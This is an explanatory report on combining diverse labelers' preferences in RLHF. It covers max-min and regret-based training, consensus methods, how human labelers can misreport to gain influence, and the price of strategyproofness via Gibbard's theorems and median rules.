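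Sharing traits helped the minority at every share in the review task, but only up to 10 percent on the maths problems. MaxMin-RLHF did better there at 15 and 20 percent, perhaps because the minority then had enough data of its own. The researchers also designed the groups to have a taste in common, which the method requires.

Max-min training also needs extra data so that the developer can correctly identify the worst-off group. In Mukherjee and colleagues' analysis, published in the AAAI proceedings in March 2026, the sufficient number of comparisons grows with the fourth power of 1/Δ, where Δ measures how clearly the worst-off group stands apart from the next. Halving Δ multiplies this part of the requirement by 16. Ordinary pooled training doesn't need this extra data because it doesn't involve identifying the worst-off group.

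### Whose rewards count as low?

If one reward model gives lower scores than the others to every answer, max-min training will optimize for that model's scores alone. Wang, Gui and colleagues (2025) point this out in *MPO* and conclude that the rewards need a common scale before the minimum is taken. They list several ways to create one. Zhong and colleagues subtract the lowest reward that any answer to the prompt could get, so the worst possible answer scores zero. Other researchers subtract the mean and divide by the standard deviation.

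Wang and colleagues instead subtract, for each prompt,

λ × log E[exp(r / λ)],

where the average E is over the starting model's answers. This quantity has a useful meaning: it is the highest value that the group could get from any policy, after the penalty. Subtracting it leaves the group's alignment gap with a minus sign in front. The policy that maximises the smallest of these numbers therefore minimises the largest alignment gap. Decision theorists call a shortfall from the best achievable result "regret", so this is a min-max regret policy.

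Min-max regret and max-min welfare can favour opposite outcomes. If we double labeler 3's rewards to 0 and 2 in the three-labeler example, without the penalty, the max-min policy chooses a two thirds of the time, as before. The min-max regret policy chooses a one third of the time, because labeler 3 loses twice as much as the others when she doesn't get her favourite. Min-max regret also has the practical advantage that adding a constant to someone's rewards doesn't change her regret, so the developer needs a common unit but no zero points.

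The method of Wang and colleagues, called MPO, also avoids the expensive reinforcement learning stage. It starts with one policy π_k for each preference and combines them:

π(y | x) is proportional to π_1(y | x)^(w_1) × … × π_K(y | x)^(w_K).

The weights w_k add up to 1. For each prompt, the products are summed over all answers, and the right weights minimize the average logarithm of this sum across prompts. Suppose one policy gives two answers with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, and another gives them with probabilities 0.1 and 0.9. The sum is 1 if either policy has all the weight. Equal weights make each product 0.3 and bring the sum to its minimum, 0.6, so the combined policy gives each answer half the time.

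One test on Qwen 2.5-7B compared MPO with MaxMin-RLHF, using preferences for helpful, harmless and humorous answers. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 judged each policy against the starting model. MPO's lowest win rate across the three preferences was 46.3 percent at λ = 0.1 and 53.1 percent at λ = 0.5, compared with 44.6 and 46.1 percent for MaxMin-RLHF. At λ = 0.5, a policy trained only to be helpful also had a higher minimum than MaxMin-RLHF, at 47.6 percent. The comparison isn't quite like for like, because MaxMin-RLHF used off-the-shelf reward models, while MPO combined policies trained directly on the preference data. MPO also has to keep every single-preference policy in memory.

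### Changing only what everybody agrees on

A developer can also avoid comparing rewards between people. Farajzadeh, Abbas and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastically Dominant Preference Optimization*, ask labelers to rank sample outputs of the starting policy. Their method moves probability from one output to another only if every labeler ranks the second at least as high. Each labeler's expected reward therefore can't fall, for any reward function consistent with her ranking.

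Suppose labeler 1 ranks a above b above c, and labeler 2 ranks b above a above c. The method can move probability from c to a or b, but not between a and b. It takes the labelers in random order and, on each turn, moves the available probability to that labeler's favourite output. If the starting policy gives each output probability 1/3, a and b each end up with probability 1/2 on average.

The paper tests this method on a simulated robot that has to find its way across a plane. Both labelers liked short routes, but only one minded crossing certain regions. The method improved the two labelers' rewards by 0.62 and 0.44 standard deviations. A rival method that learns from pairwise preferences improved one labeler's reward by 1.80 and lowered the other's by 0.22, for a higher average. The guarantee is weaker than max-min welfare in one respect, since it protects everyone against losing but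 doesn't try to raise the worst-off as far as possible. The paper doesn't report a test on a language model.

### How seeming worse off pays

These methods all take the labelers' feedback at face value. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that MaxMin-RLHF is not strategyproof with a small example. Rewards are weighted sums of two features. Answer a has features (1/2, 1/2) and answer b has (3/4, 0). Labeler 1's true weights are (1, 0) and labeler 2's are (1/2, 1/2), which gives these rewards:

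| | Answer a | Answer b |
|---|---|---|
| Labeler 1 | 1/2 | 3/4 |
| Labeler 2 | 1/2 | 3/8 |

If both labelers are honest, labeler 2 is never better off than labeler 1, so max-min picks labeler 2's favourite, a, and both get 1/2. If labeler 1 instead claims that her weights are (1, −1), her reported reward for a drops to 0, while her reported reward for b stays at 3/4. The proof allows the rule to choose only a or b. The lowest reported reward is 0 under a and 3/8 under b, so the rule switches to b, and labeler 1's true reward rises from 1/2 to 3/4.

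A language model can also mix the two answers, which reduces the effect of the misreport. If p is the probability of a, labeler 1's expected reported reward is 3/4 × (1 − p) and labeler 2's is 3/8 + p/8. The max-min policy sets these equal, at p = 3/7. Labeler 1's true expected reward is then 9/14, about 0.64, and labeler 2's falls from 1/2 to 3/7, about 0.43.

Labeler 1 has an even better lie. She can report half her true weights, (1/2, 0), so that a seems worth 1/4 to her and b seems worth 3/8. She now appears worse off than labeler 2 under every mix that includes a, so the max-min policy always gives b, even though it is free to mix, and she gets 3/4. Her report only understates how much she values each answer. It still shows that she prefers b, and it doesn't invent a dislike of anything.

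Max-min training maximizes the reward of whichever labeler appears worst off, so a labeler gains influence by understating her rewards, whereas under averaging she gains it by overstating how much she cares. The first example in this report can show this contrast, because all three objectives choose a when both labelers are honest. The example in the proof can't, because averaging and Nash welfare choose b there even with honest reports. The two examples differ only in labeler 2's reward from b, which is 0 in the first example and 3/8 in the proof. The table gives labeler 1's true expected reward after various reports under these three objectives and min-max regret.

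| Labeler 1's reported rewards for a and b | Utilitarian | Max-min | Nash | Min-max regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 and 3/4 (the truth) | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.58 |
| 1/4 and 3/8 (everything halved) | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| 3/2 and 9/4 (everything tripled) | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.65 |
| 0 and 3/4 (only a lowered) | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.65 |

Halving everything pays only under max-min, and tripling everything pays under averaging and min-max regret. Neither affects the Nash policy, which doesn't depend on the scale of any one labeler's rewards. But Nash welfare responds to proportions, so labeler 1 gains by claiming that a is worth nothing to her, which makes b look infinitely better in relative terms. (How much labelers can gain under exact Nash and max-min rules is a separate question, which has precise answers when they only approve or reject.)

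The damage under max-min can be as bad as the near-total loss that Kleine Buening and colleagues construct for averaging. If labeler 1 divides all her rewards by 100, the max-min policy gives b more than 98 percent of the time. Labeler 2's reward then falls from 0.5 to less than 0.01, even though the rule is meant to protect the worst-off person.

Real labelers would have to tell this lie through their picks. With a precision of 1, an honest labeler 1 picks b over a 56 percent of the time. To halve her reported rewards, she answers every comparison less consistently and picks b only 53 percent of the time, and the policy then gives her b more often. To divide them by 100, she would have to pick b 50.06 percent of the time, and the reward model could not detect so slight a preference from any realistic number of comparisons. Noise in the data therefore limits how much she can shrink her reported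 rewards.

Honest labelers can cause the same problem by accident, because someone who answers carelessly also looks like someone who gets little from any answer. Similarly, Mukherjee and colleagues derive that the worst-off group is the one whose ideal policy spreads its probability most evenly over the answers. This can't be true for every choice of zero point for the rewards, since adding a constant to a group's rewards can lift it out of last place without changing its ideal policy. But where it holds, max-min training gives priority to the group whose preferences look weakest.

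### Can a developer block these lies?

If every labeler's rewards are rescaled to run from 0 for her worst answer to 1 for her best, she gains nothing by halving or tripling them all. With only two answers, she can then lie only about which one she prefers, and that lie can't help her. With three answers, she can also misreport the value of the middle one. Suppose labeler 1 values x, m and y at 1, 0.6 and 0, and labeler 2 values them at 0, 0.6 and 1. If both report honestly, the max-min policy always gives m, and both get 0.6. If labeler 1 claims that m is worth only 0.5 to her, the policy gives x about 9 percent of the time to compensate her, and m otherwise. Her true reward rises to 0.64 and labeler 2's falls to 0.55.

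The consensus method of Farajzadeh and colleagues uses only rankings, so a labeler can't understate her rewards, but she can misreport her ranking. In the example with outputs a, b and c, labeler 1 can falsely rank c above b. The method then can't move probability from c to b, so all of c's probability goes to a. Labeler 1 gets her favourite output two thirds of the time instead of half. Labeler 2 is still no worse off than under the starting policy, so the guarantee holds, but she gets less of the improvement.

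Grouping labelers offers some protection against a single dishonest labeler. In the Tulu2-7B experiments, each group had 30 labelers in training, so one labeler supplied only a thirtieth of the data behind her group's reward model. Labelers who coordinate can supply a larger share. A labeler's picks also determine which group she joins, so she could answer like a member of a different group and then pull its reward model in a direction she likes. Sharing traits between groups, as Mukherjee and colleagues do, lets her comparisons affect the reward functions of groups she doesn't belong to.

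### What experiments have measured

The experiments on max-min training described here all use labels that follow a fixed preference, so none includes a labeler who changes her answers to influence the policy. Chakraborty and colleagues used GPT-4 with written instructions for each group, and Mukherjee and colleagues used scoring formulas for the reviews and the maths problems. Kleine Buening and colleagues show the incentive to lie mathematically, using examples with two answers.

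Newer work trains language models under more than one welfare objective. In *Who Should We Listen to More?*, Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026) consider a developer who can afford human labels for only some comparisons and has an AI model guess the rest. They measure how accurately the training data reflect each person's preferences, combine these accuracies into one welfare number, and choose the human labels that raise that number most. One setting maximises average accuracy, and another gives extra weight to a designated group and to people whose preferences the data represent badly.

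They then trained Qwen3-4B, a small language model, on the resulting data. With human labels for 20 percent of comparisons, the setting with extra weights closed 75 to 86 percent of the gap in predictive quality between training on AI guesses alone and training on true labels alone. Welfare here means the accuracy of the training data, not the reward people get from a shared policy, and the "human" labels came from existing datasets that the researchers treated as the truth. Their method chooses all the comparisons before any answers come in, so within that round a person couldn't attract more of the budget by answering falsely.

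To test strategic reporting directly, one could train the same model twice under each objective, once on honest comparisons and once with one group's comparisons generated from the lie that benefits it most. Comparing the two policies on each group's true rewards would show how much of the gain in the table above remains despite noise in the comparisons and the penalty for moving away from the starting model.

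## If nothing is assumed about the labelers' rewards, does the objective change the price?

A strategyproof rule must remove labelers' incentive to overstate rewards under averaging and to understate them under max-min, whatever their true rewards are. For utilitarian welfare, Kleine Buening and colleagues (NeurIPS 2025) show that with k labelers, any strategyproof form of RLHF can do k times worse than the best policy, even with unlimited comparisons. The same factor applies to max-min and Nash welfare as long as the policy can mix answers. If the rule has to choose a single answer, the price differs across the three objectives.

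### What the random-labeler rule guarantees

Each labeler's rewards are scaled so that her worst answer gets 0 and her best gets 1. Under the random-labeler rule, the policy gives her favourite answer with probability at least 1/k, and her reward is never below 0. Her expected reward is therefore at least 1/k, whatever the others want.

If every labeler gets at least 1/k, then the average, the geometric mean and the minimum are all at least 1/k. None of the three can exceed 1 under any policy, so the best welfare is at most k times the rule's welfare. The price of strategyproofness is therefore at most k for all three objectives.

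This guarantee holds even when labelers' best answers are worth different amounts. If a labeler's best answer is worth M to her, the rule gives her at least M/k, and each objective still keeps at least 1/k of its optimum. But the guarantee requires each labeler's worst answer to be worth zero to her.

### Rewards of different sizes

If rewards can be any size, it is easy to see for two of the objectives whether another strategyproof rule can do better than the random-labeler rule. Suppose each of k labelers cares about a different answer and values all others at 0. If a labeler's reward for her answer rises from 1 to 100, she still wants to get that answer as often as possible. A strategyproof rule must therefore give it the same probability in both cases, because otherwise she would report whichever number made that answer more likely.

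When all the rewards are 1, the k probabilities add up to at most 1, so at least one labeler's answer has a probability of 1/k or less. Call her labeler 1. If her reward is really a very large number X, always giving her answer achieves the best average, X/k. The rule still gives it at most 1/k of the time, so the ratio approaches k as X grows. *Who to Trust for Truthfully Maximizing Welfare?* (2015) uses a similar argument, with as many people as outcomes, to show that no truthful rule without payments or verification can guarantee more than picking an outcome blindly at random.

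Max-min welfare has the opposite problem. If labeler 1's reward is very small, the max-min policy compensates by giving her preferred answer nearly all the time. The rule can't adjust for the size of her reward here either, so she gets at most 1/k of the reward she could have had, and the ratio again approaches k.

The table shows this for four labelers under the random-labeler rule, which mixes the four answers evenly. The other three labelers' rewards stay at 1.

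| Labeler 1's reward for her answer | Ratio for the average | Ratio for the minimum | Ratio for the geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 100 | 3.88 | 1.33 | 1 |
| 0.01 | 1.33 | 3.88 | 1 |

Nash welfare loses nothing in any row, because the even mix is the Nash policy, and multiplying one labeler's rewards doesn't change that policy. But neither choosing Nash welfare nor putting everybody's rewards on the same scale from 0 to 1 avoids the factor k, because a strategyproof rule also has trouble finding a compromise.

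### From policies to elections

In *Manipulation of Voting Schemes*, Gibbard (1973) proved that any rule that picks a single winner from voters' rankings without using chance is open to strategic voting, unless it has at most two possible winners or is a dictatorship that always gives one particular voter her first choice among the possible winners. Mark Satterthwaite proved the same theorem independently.

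Kleine Buening and colleagues apply the theorem by turning any election into an RLHF problem. There is one prompt, and each candidate becomes an answer. With m candidates, each voter becomes a labeler with these rewards, where δ is a very small number:

- 1 for her first choice,
- 1 − δ for her second choice,
- δ × (m − j) for her j-th choice, if j is 3 or more.

These rewards run from 0 to 1, since the last choice gets 0. The developer's strategyproof method then chooses an answer, and the matching candidate wins the election. This procedure is a voting rule that voters can't manipulate, because if a voter could get a candidate she ranks higher by lying, the corresponding labeler could get a higher reward by lying. The rule must therefore be a dictatorship or have at most two possible winners.

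If labeler 1 is the dictator, the rule picks her favourite even when it is everyone else's last choice and her second choice is everyone else's favourite. The total reward can then be 1, when her second choice would have given almost k. A rule with only two possible winners can do even worse, because everyone might value a third answer highly and those two at almost nothing. A strategyproof method that always gives a single answer can therefore lose a factor of k in average welfare.

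### When the policy can mix answers

A language model can give different answers to the same prompt, so the theorem has to cover voting rules that use chance. In *Manipulation of Schemes that Mix Voting with Chance*, Gibbard (1977) considers rules that take everyone's ranking and assign each candidate a probability of winning. He calls a rule unilateral if only one voter's ballot can affect the outcome, and duple if the winner always comes from a fixed pair of candidates. He proves that every strategyproof rule is a probability mixture of unilateral and duple rules.

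Drawing a ballot at random and electing its first choice is a mixture of unilateral rules. With labelers as the voters, this is the random-labeler rule. Drawing two candidates at random and holding a majority vote between them is a mixture of duple rules. Gibbard calls both unattractive, and by his theorem every other strategyproof rule is built in much the same way.

Unilateral rules include more than dictatorships. For example, a rule that picks one voter in advance and then chooses at random between her top two candidates ignores everyone else, but it doesn't always elect her favorite. This rule is still strategyproof, and the blog post *Stating the probabilistic Gibbard-Sattherthwaite Theorem* (2013) points out that the same is true for any number of top choices. *Truthful approximations to range voting* (2013) also notes that a truthful unilateral rule need not be a dictatorship.

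The distinction affects the proof of the factor k. In the March 2025 version of their paper, Kleine Buening and colleagues describe randomized strategyproof rules as mixtures of dictatorial rules and duples. They test these rules on a case where each labeler has a different favourite answer but all share a second choice worth 1 − δ to each. No dictatorship chooses this common answer, and a duple will usually miss it too, because it can choose between only two of very many answers. The average reward then falls to about 1/k.

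However, a rule that picks a labeler at random and then picks one of her top two answers at random gives the common answer half the time. With ten labelers, its average reward in this case is about 0.55, far above 0.1.

The result holds again in a harder test case. Each labeler has r private favourites, each worth almost 1 to her and almost 0 to everyone else. She ranks the common answer next, at slightly less than her favourites but still almost 1, and values everything else at almost 0. If the policy always gives the common answer, everybody gets almost 1, so the best achievable welfare is almost 1 for all three objectives.

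We want to know how often a strategyproof rule can give the common answer. A rule might favour that answer by name, so we assign the m names to the answers at random and average over the assignments.

1. A duple rule can choose from two names only. The common answer has one of them with probability 2/m.
2. A unilateral rule heeds one labeler, and after the random naming only her ranking matters. The rule can't give a lower-ranked answer more probability than a higher-ranked one, because she would then swap the two in her report. Each of her r private favourites therefore gets at least as much probability as the common answer, which gets at most 1/(r + 1).

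If there are at least 2(r + 1) answers, both limits are at most 1/(r + 1), and so is the limit for any mixture. All other answers give an average reward of at most about 1/k, since each is worth much to one labeler at most. The rule's average welfare is therefore at most about

1/(r + 1) + (1 − 1/(r + 1)) / k.

Dividing 1 by this gives a ratio of at least k(r + 1)/(k + r), up to the small amounts by which the rewards differ from 0 and 1. The limit holds on average over the ways of naming the answers, so the rule does no better for at least one of them.

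With four labelers, the numbers are:

| Private favourites per labeler (r) | Answers needed | Ratio is at least about |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 1.60 |
| 9 | 37 | 3.08 |
| 99 | 397 | 3.88 |
| 999 | 3,997 | 3.99 |

The same ratios apply to max-min and Nash welfare. Under any policy, neither can exceed the average, so the rule's minimum and geometric mean are also at most about 1/k when r is large, while choosing the common answer would make both close to 1. Together with the upper bound from the random-labeler rule, this means the price approaches k for all three objectives as the number of possible answers grows.

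The number of private favourites, r, has to be large because a rule can be designed for any particular r. Drawing a labeler and choosing at random from her top r + 1 answers reaches the limit in the formula exactly. But that rule does poorly when labelers have more than r private favourites or when a labeler likes only one answer. For a language model, r can easily be large, because a labeler's favourite answer usually has thousands of rewordings that she likes almost as much.

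In this case nobody benefits from the loss, because the random-labeler rule gives each labeler about 1/k when all of them would rather have the common answer every time. For elections with at least three candidates, Gibbard proves that a strategyproof rule is a mixture of dictatorships if it never elects a candidate whom every voter ranks below some other candidate. If, in addition, there is never another lottery that every voter would prefer to the rule's own, the rule is a single dictatorship. So a developer can avoid the waste and keep the rule strategyproof only by always following the same labeler. The labelers would then never unanimously prefer another lottery, but the ones not followed could be left with nothing.

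All of these results rely on labelers being free to rank the answers in any order. Kleine Buening and colleagues restrict the set of possible policies, which lets them use a median rule and avoid the factor k.

### Rules that read how strongly people feel

Gibbard's theorem is about rankings, but a developer who fits reward functions also learns how strong labelers' preferences are. Can a strategyproof rule use this extra information to do better?

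The reduction to elections works for rules that always give one answer, because a labeler's choice between two answers depends only on which she prefers. With lotteries, the strength of her preferences also matters. Suppose a rule ignores everyone except labeler 1 and lets her choose between b for certain and a lottery with a 60 percent chance of a and a 40 percent chance of c. This rule is strategyproof because she always gets the option she prefers.

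Suppose the developer feeds the rule rankings instead, counting a labeler's first choice as 1, her second as 0.99 and her last as 0. If she ranks a above b above c, the rule gives her b. But if b is really worth only 0.1 to her, she will claim to rank c second, because the rule will then give her the lottery, which is worth 0.6 to her. An election made from a strategyproof rule can therefore be open to manipulation, in which case Gibbard's 1977 theorem doesn't apply to it.

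A later paper, Gibbard's *Straightforwardness of Game Forms with Lotteries as Outcomes* (1978), partly fills this gap. It extends the result to any system with finitely many possible reports, provided that every participant has a report that is best whatever the others do. A form on which labelers rate each answer from 0 to 10 could be such a system, and so could a fixed list of comparisons. The limit of 1/(r + 1) still applies, because its derivation did not assume that unilateral rules use only rankings.

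Labelers who report exact reward functions can submit infinitely many different reports, and no full description of the strategyproof rules exists for this case. Wojtowicz and colleagues note that finding all such rules for people who maximise expected reward is a long-standing open problem, even with a finite list of outcomes. So on the 0-to-1 scale, k is an upper limit on the price for every objective, but these theorems don't settle whether a rule that uses exact rewards can beat it.

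There is no such gap for utilitarian and max-min welfare when rewards can be any size. The argument with labelers who each want a single answer applies to every strategyproof rule, including those that use exact rewards. The model of Kleine Buening and colleagues caps the size of rewards but doesn't require everyone's to be equally large, so their factor k for average welfare holds in that model despite the problems with the proof.

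Exact ties are another exception. Gibbard's example is a serial dictatorship, in which a first voter gets her favourite and, if several candidates tie for it, a second voter chooses among them. This is strategyproof but isn't a mixture of unilateral and duple rules. If the common answer were worth exactly as much to every labeler as her private favourites, this rule would select it, because the first labeler would be indifferent and the second would choose the common answer. But if the common answer is worth 0.999 to the first labeler and her favourites are worth 1, she gets a private favourite and the others get almost nothing.

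### Groups of unequal size

The factor k applies when all k labelers want different things. In practice many labelers may agree, and then the loss differs across the three objectives even if the policy can mix.

Suppose the labelers fall into two groups. Each group has a favourite answer that is worthless to the other group, and a third answer is worth almost 1 to everyone. Under the random-labeler rule, each person's expected reward is her group's share of the labelers. The table gives the ratio of the best welfare to the rule's welfare, counting each person separately.

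| Sizes of the groups | Average | Geometric mean | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% and 50% | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2 |
| 80% and 20% | 1.47 | 1.65 | 5 |
| 99% and 1% | 1.02 | 1.06 | 100 |

Average welfare falls only slightly when one group is very large, because most people get their favourite most of the time. The geometric mean gives more weight to the small group but still depends on that group's size. The minimum depends only on the small group's welfare, so the ratio grows without limit as that group shrinks.

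A developer who knew the groups beforehand could give each an equal share of the mix, and the ratio would be 2 for the worst-off. But if the developer has to infer the groups from the labelers' reports, members of a group can gain by reporting different favourites. Suppose the rule gives equal weight to every distinct favourite reported. If one member of the large group names a rewording of her favourite that she likes almost as much, her group gets two thirds of the mix instead of half.

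### When the policy has to commit to one answer

So far, the policy could answer the same prompt in different ways. Now suppose it can't. The developer might want a model that always gives the same answer to a given prompt, or might draw one labeler at random, train the model on her preferences alone and deploy it to everyone.

In the table's example, four labelers each have one favourite that the others value at 0, and all of them value a common answer at 0.99. The first row is the best policy. The second is the random-labeler rule when a single model mixes the four favourites, which Wojtowicz and colleagues showed is possible. In the third, the developer draws one labeler once and deploys her favourite policy.

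| Policy | Average | Geometric mean | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the common answer | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| One model that mixes the favourites | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| One labeler's favourite, drawn once | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |

The average is the same in the last two rows because it depends only on the total reward, and one favourite gives the same total as the mix. The geometric mean and the minimum also depend on how the rewards are divided. In the third row, each labeler could expect 0.25 before the draw, but the model people then use gives one labeler 1 and the other three 0.

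The other strategyproof rules of the kinds in Gibbard's theorem have the same problem. With r private favourites per labeler, such a rule chooses the common answer with probability at most 1/(r + 1). Any other answer gives at least one labeler a reward of almost 0, so the expected minimum is at most about 1/(r + 1), which approaches 0 as r grows. The same is true of the expected geometric mean. The price for max-min and Nash welfare is therefore unbounded, while the utilitarian price is still at most k.

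The price is also unbounded for max-min and Nash if the rule is deterministic and there are at least three answers. By the 1973 theorem, such a rule either follows a dictator or has at most two possible answers. The dictator's favourite may be another labeler's worst answer, and each of the two possible answers may be some labeler's worst, even if everyone would be happy with a third. The utilitarian price is k, because a dictator always gets 1, which makes the average at least 1/k.

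Whether mixing protects people depends on how often they use the system. Someone who asks a chatbot for advice every day will get roughly her share of answers she likes. If the system makes a decision only once, such as how to allocate a kidney, mixing answers has the same effect as drawing one labeler, and no later decision makes up for the loser's loss.

With many prompts, a developer can share influence without randomness by following labeler 1 on some prompts, labeler 2 on others, and so on. Each labeler decides only her own prompts, so she has no reason to lie. If the prompts matter about equally to everybody, each labeler gets at least about 1/k. A labeler who cares mainly about a few prompts may get much less, because those prompts might go to someone else.

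Labelers could also vote on each prompt, as they in effect do in pooled training when they make no mistakes. Wojtowicz and colleagues show that, for questions with two possible answers, any such voting rule is strategyproof as long as more votes for an answer never make that answer less likely.

But a majority vote on each question can be much worse than following a random labeler. Suppose three labelers face three yes-or-no questions, and each cares mostly about a different one. A "yes" on that question is worth 0.98 to her, and a "no" on each of the other two is worth 0.01. Every question then gets two votes for "no" and one for "yes", so "no" wins all three and each labeler gets 0.02. Answering "yes" to everything would give each of them 0.98, and following a random labeler would give each 0.34 on average.

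## When each labeler has an ideal point on a line, why does it cost more to protect the worst-off?

The price can reach k when labelers can rank the possible answers in any order, but a developer often knows that their preferences are more limited. Suppose labelers disagree only about how long answers should be, and their ideal lengths are 100, 200 and 400 words. Each likes an answer less the further its length is from her ideal, so none of them ranks 200 words last of these three lengths. Gibbard's theorems therefore don't rule out a good strategyproof rule here.

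Economists and computer scientists call this problem facility location, after the question of where on a street to build a library that everyone wants close to home. Procaccia and Tennenholtz (2013), in *Approximate Mechanism Design without Money*, made it the standard test case for strategyproof rules without payments. Each labeler i has an ideal point x_i on a line. The rule chooses a point y from the reports, and labeler i loses the distance |y − x_i|, or the expected distance if y is random. A utilitarian wants the total distance to be as small as possible, and someone who cares about the worst-off wants the largest distance to be as small as possible. The price is the rule's distance divided by the smallest possible distance, in the worst case. (Nash welfare enters only once distances become rewards with a zero point.)

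### What the line assumes

The basic assumption is that preferences are single-peaked, which means that a labeler prefers the nearer of two outcomes on the same side of her ideal point. This is plausible for length, tone or a tax rate, but it can fail. A programmer might want either a full tutorial of 800 words or a 20-word fix, and have no use for 300 words. Suppose two other labelers want 20 and 300 words, and the rule chooses the middle report. If the programmer reports 800, she gets 300 words, her worst outcome, so she does better by claiming to want 20, which gets her 20.

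Measuring losses by distance requires further assumptions. A hundred words too many must be exactly as bad as a hundred too few, and equally bad for every labeler. The results about lotteries also assume that each labeler is indifferent between an answer that is 100 words off and an even chance of one that is exact or 200 words off. A labeler's ideal length surely depends on the question, so a developer would have to apply the rule separately to each kind of prompt.

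### Why the median costs nothing

With an odd number of labelers, no outcome has a smaller total distance from their ideal points than the median ideal point. We can pair the lowest ideal point with the highest, the second lowest with the second highest, and so on, which leaves the median unpaired. For any outcome, the distances to the two points in a pair add up to at least the gap between them, and to exactly that gap if the outcome lies between them. The median lies between the points in every pair and is at distance 0 from itself, so it minimizes every part of the total.

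The median rule is also strategyproof. If a labeler's ideal is below the median, reporting a different point below the median doesn't change the outcome, and reporting a point above it can only move the outcome up, away from her ideal. The same holds in reverse for labelers above the median, and the median labeler already has her ideal. Groups can't gain by misreporting together either, because moving the median up requires at least one member whose ideal is at or below it to report a point above it, which leaves her worse off.

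With an even number of labelers, every point between the two middle reports minimises the total distance, but the rule has to choose one of those two reports because averaging them would reward exaggeration. If two labelers want 100 and 300 words, the average is 200, but the second could raise it to 300 by claiming to want 500.

The price for total distance is therefore 1. It is also 1 for the average reward if each labeler's reward is a constant minus her distance, because the median then maximises the average too. A labeler gains nothing by exaggerating because the outcome that minimises total distance depends only on how many labelers lie on each side of it. A labeler who wants 300 words and one who wants 3,000 have the same influence on a median of 200.

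Ordinary pooled training doesn't always find the median, though. Suppose length runs from 0 to 1, three labelers want 0, two want 1/2, and each always picks whichever of two lengths is closer to their ideal. If the comparisons use random lengths, 1/2 wins 70 percent of its comparisons and 0 wins 60 percent. By the Borda result of Siththaranjan and colleagues, the pooled reward model ranks 1/2 highest, although three of the five labelers want 0 and the labelers' total distance from 1/2 is 1.5, compared with 1 from 0. To apply the median rule, the developer needs each labeler's own ideal point. A few well-chosen comparisons can locate it if she answers consistently, and the developer doesn't need to know how strong her preferences are. For example, if she picks 200 words over 400, her ideal is below 300, and the next comparison can narrow the range again.

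### Moulin's theorem

The median isn't the only strategyproof rule on a line. *Strategyproof Aggregation in Euclidean Spaces* (Jia, 2026) summarises a 1980 theorem by Hervé Moulin that describes others. It covers rules that ask people only for their ideal points, treat everyone alike, and never choose an outcome when another would be better for someone and worse for nobody. If people can have any single-peaked preferences, such a rule is strategyproof exactly when it takes the median of the k labelers' reports and k − 1 fixed votes, which the developer chooses in advance.

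Suppose three labelers report 0.2, 0.3 and 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1. The outcome depends on where the developer has put the two fixed votes:

| Fixed votes | Outcome | Resulting rule |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | 0.3 | Median of the reports |
| 0 and 0 | 0.2 | Lowest report |
| 1/2 and 1/2 | 0.5 | Midpoint-or-nearest rule |

The midpoint-or-nearest rule chooses 1/2 if there are reports on both sides of it, and otherwise the report nearest to 1/2. Fixed votes work like a default length that labelers can override only if enough of them agree. Fixed votes don't depend on the reports, so they give nobody a reason to lie.

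Moving the fixed votes away from the ends makes the outcome worse for a utilitarian. In the example, the total distance rises from 0.7 at the median of the reports to 0.9 at 1/2. The labeler who wants 0.9 gains, since her distance falls from 0.6 to 0.4. The largest distance is minimized at 0.55, where it is 0.35, so the midpoint-or-nearest rule comes much closer to the minimum here than the median does. The rule doesn't always come close, though. If two labelers want 0.6 and 1, it chooses 0.6, and the largest distance is 0.4, when choosing 0.8 would have made it 0.2.

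### Why the worst-off cost more

The outcome that minimizes the largest distance to any labeler's ideal point is the midpoint between the lowest and highest ideal points. It depends only on those two extremes, so a labeler at either end can move it towards her own ideal by exaggerating. If the ideals are 0 and 1, the midpoint is 1/2, and the labeler at 1 can move it to 1 by reporting 2. Limiting reports to a fixed scale doesn't solve this, because labelers whose ideals are inside the scale still have room to exaggerate. Procaccia and Tennenholtz note that their results also hold on an interval.

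They prove that no deterministic strategyproof rule can guarantee less than twice the smallest possible largest distance. A version of the argument goes as follows:

1. Suppose the rule guarantees less than twice the optimum, and two labelers report 0 and 1. The best largest distance is 1/2, so the rule must choose a point y where the largest distance is less than 1. That point lies strictly between 0 and 1.
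2. Now suppose the true ideals are 0 and y. The best largest distance is y/2, so by the same reasoning the rule must choose a point strictly between 0 and y.
3. The labeler whose ideal is y can report 1 instead. The reports are then 0 and 1, the rule chooses y, and her distance falls to 0. The rule is therefore not strategyproof.

Adding labelers doesn't change the result. If y is at least 1/2, the additional labelers can all have the ideal 1/2, which affects neither optimum. If y is below 1/2, the mirror image of the argument works, with true ideals y and 1.

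Always choosing one particular labeler's ideal point is enough to achieve a ratio of 2. Let R be the largest distance from any labeler's ideal point to the best outcome. Every labeler's ideal point is within R of the best outcome, so none is more than 2R from the chosen point. The median rule also guarantees 2, because its outcome is always some labeler's ideal point.

A developer who has to choose one length can thus use the median for either objective, since no deterministic strategyproof rule has a better guarantee for the total distance or for the largest. The price of strategyproofness differs because the median is compared with a different best outcome under each objective. With ideals of 0, 0 and 1, the median is 0, which minimizes the total distance, but the best outcome for the worst-off labeler is the midpoint, 1/2. The midpoint-or-nearest rule chooses 1/2 here, but no strategyproof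 rule chooses the midpoint for every set of ideals.

### Drawing lots between the ends and the middle

Lotteries can lower the price of strategyproofness when the objective is to minimize the largest distance. Procaccia and Tennenholtz propose the left-right-middle lottery, which chooses the lowest report with probability 1/4, the highest with probability 1/4, and the midpoint between them with probability 1/2. If the extreme ideals are 0 and 1, the largest distance is 1 when the lottery chooses an end and 1/2 when it chooses the midpoint. The expected largest distance is 1/4 × 1 + 1/4 × 1 + 1/2 × 1/2 = 3/4. The best possible is 1/2, so the ratio is 3/2.

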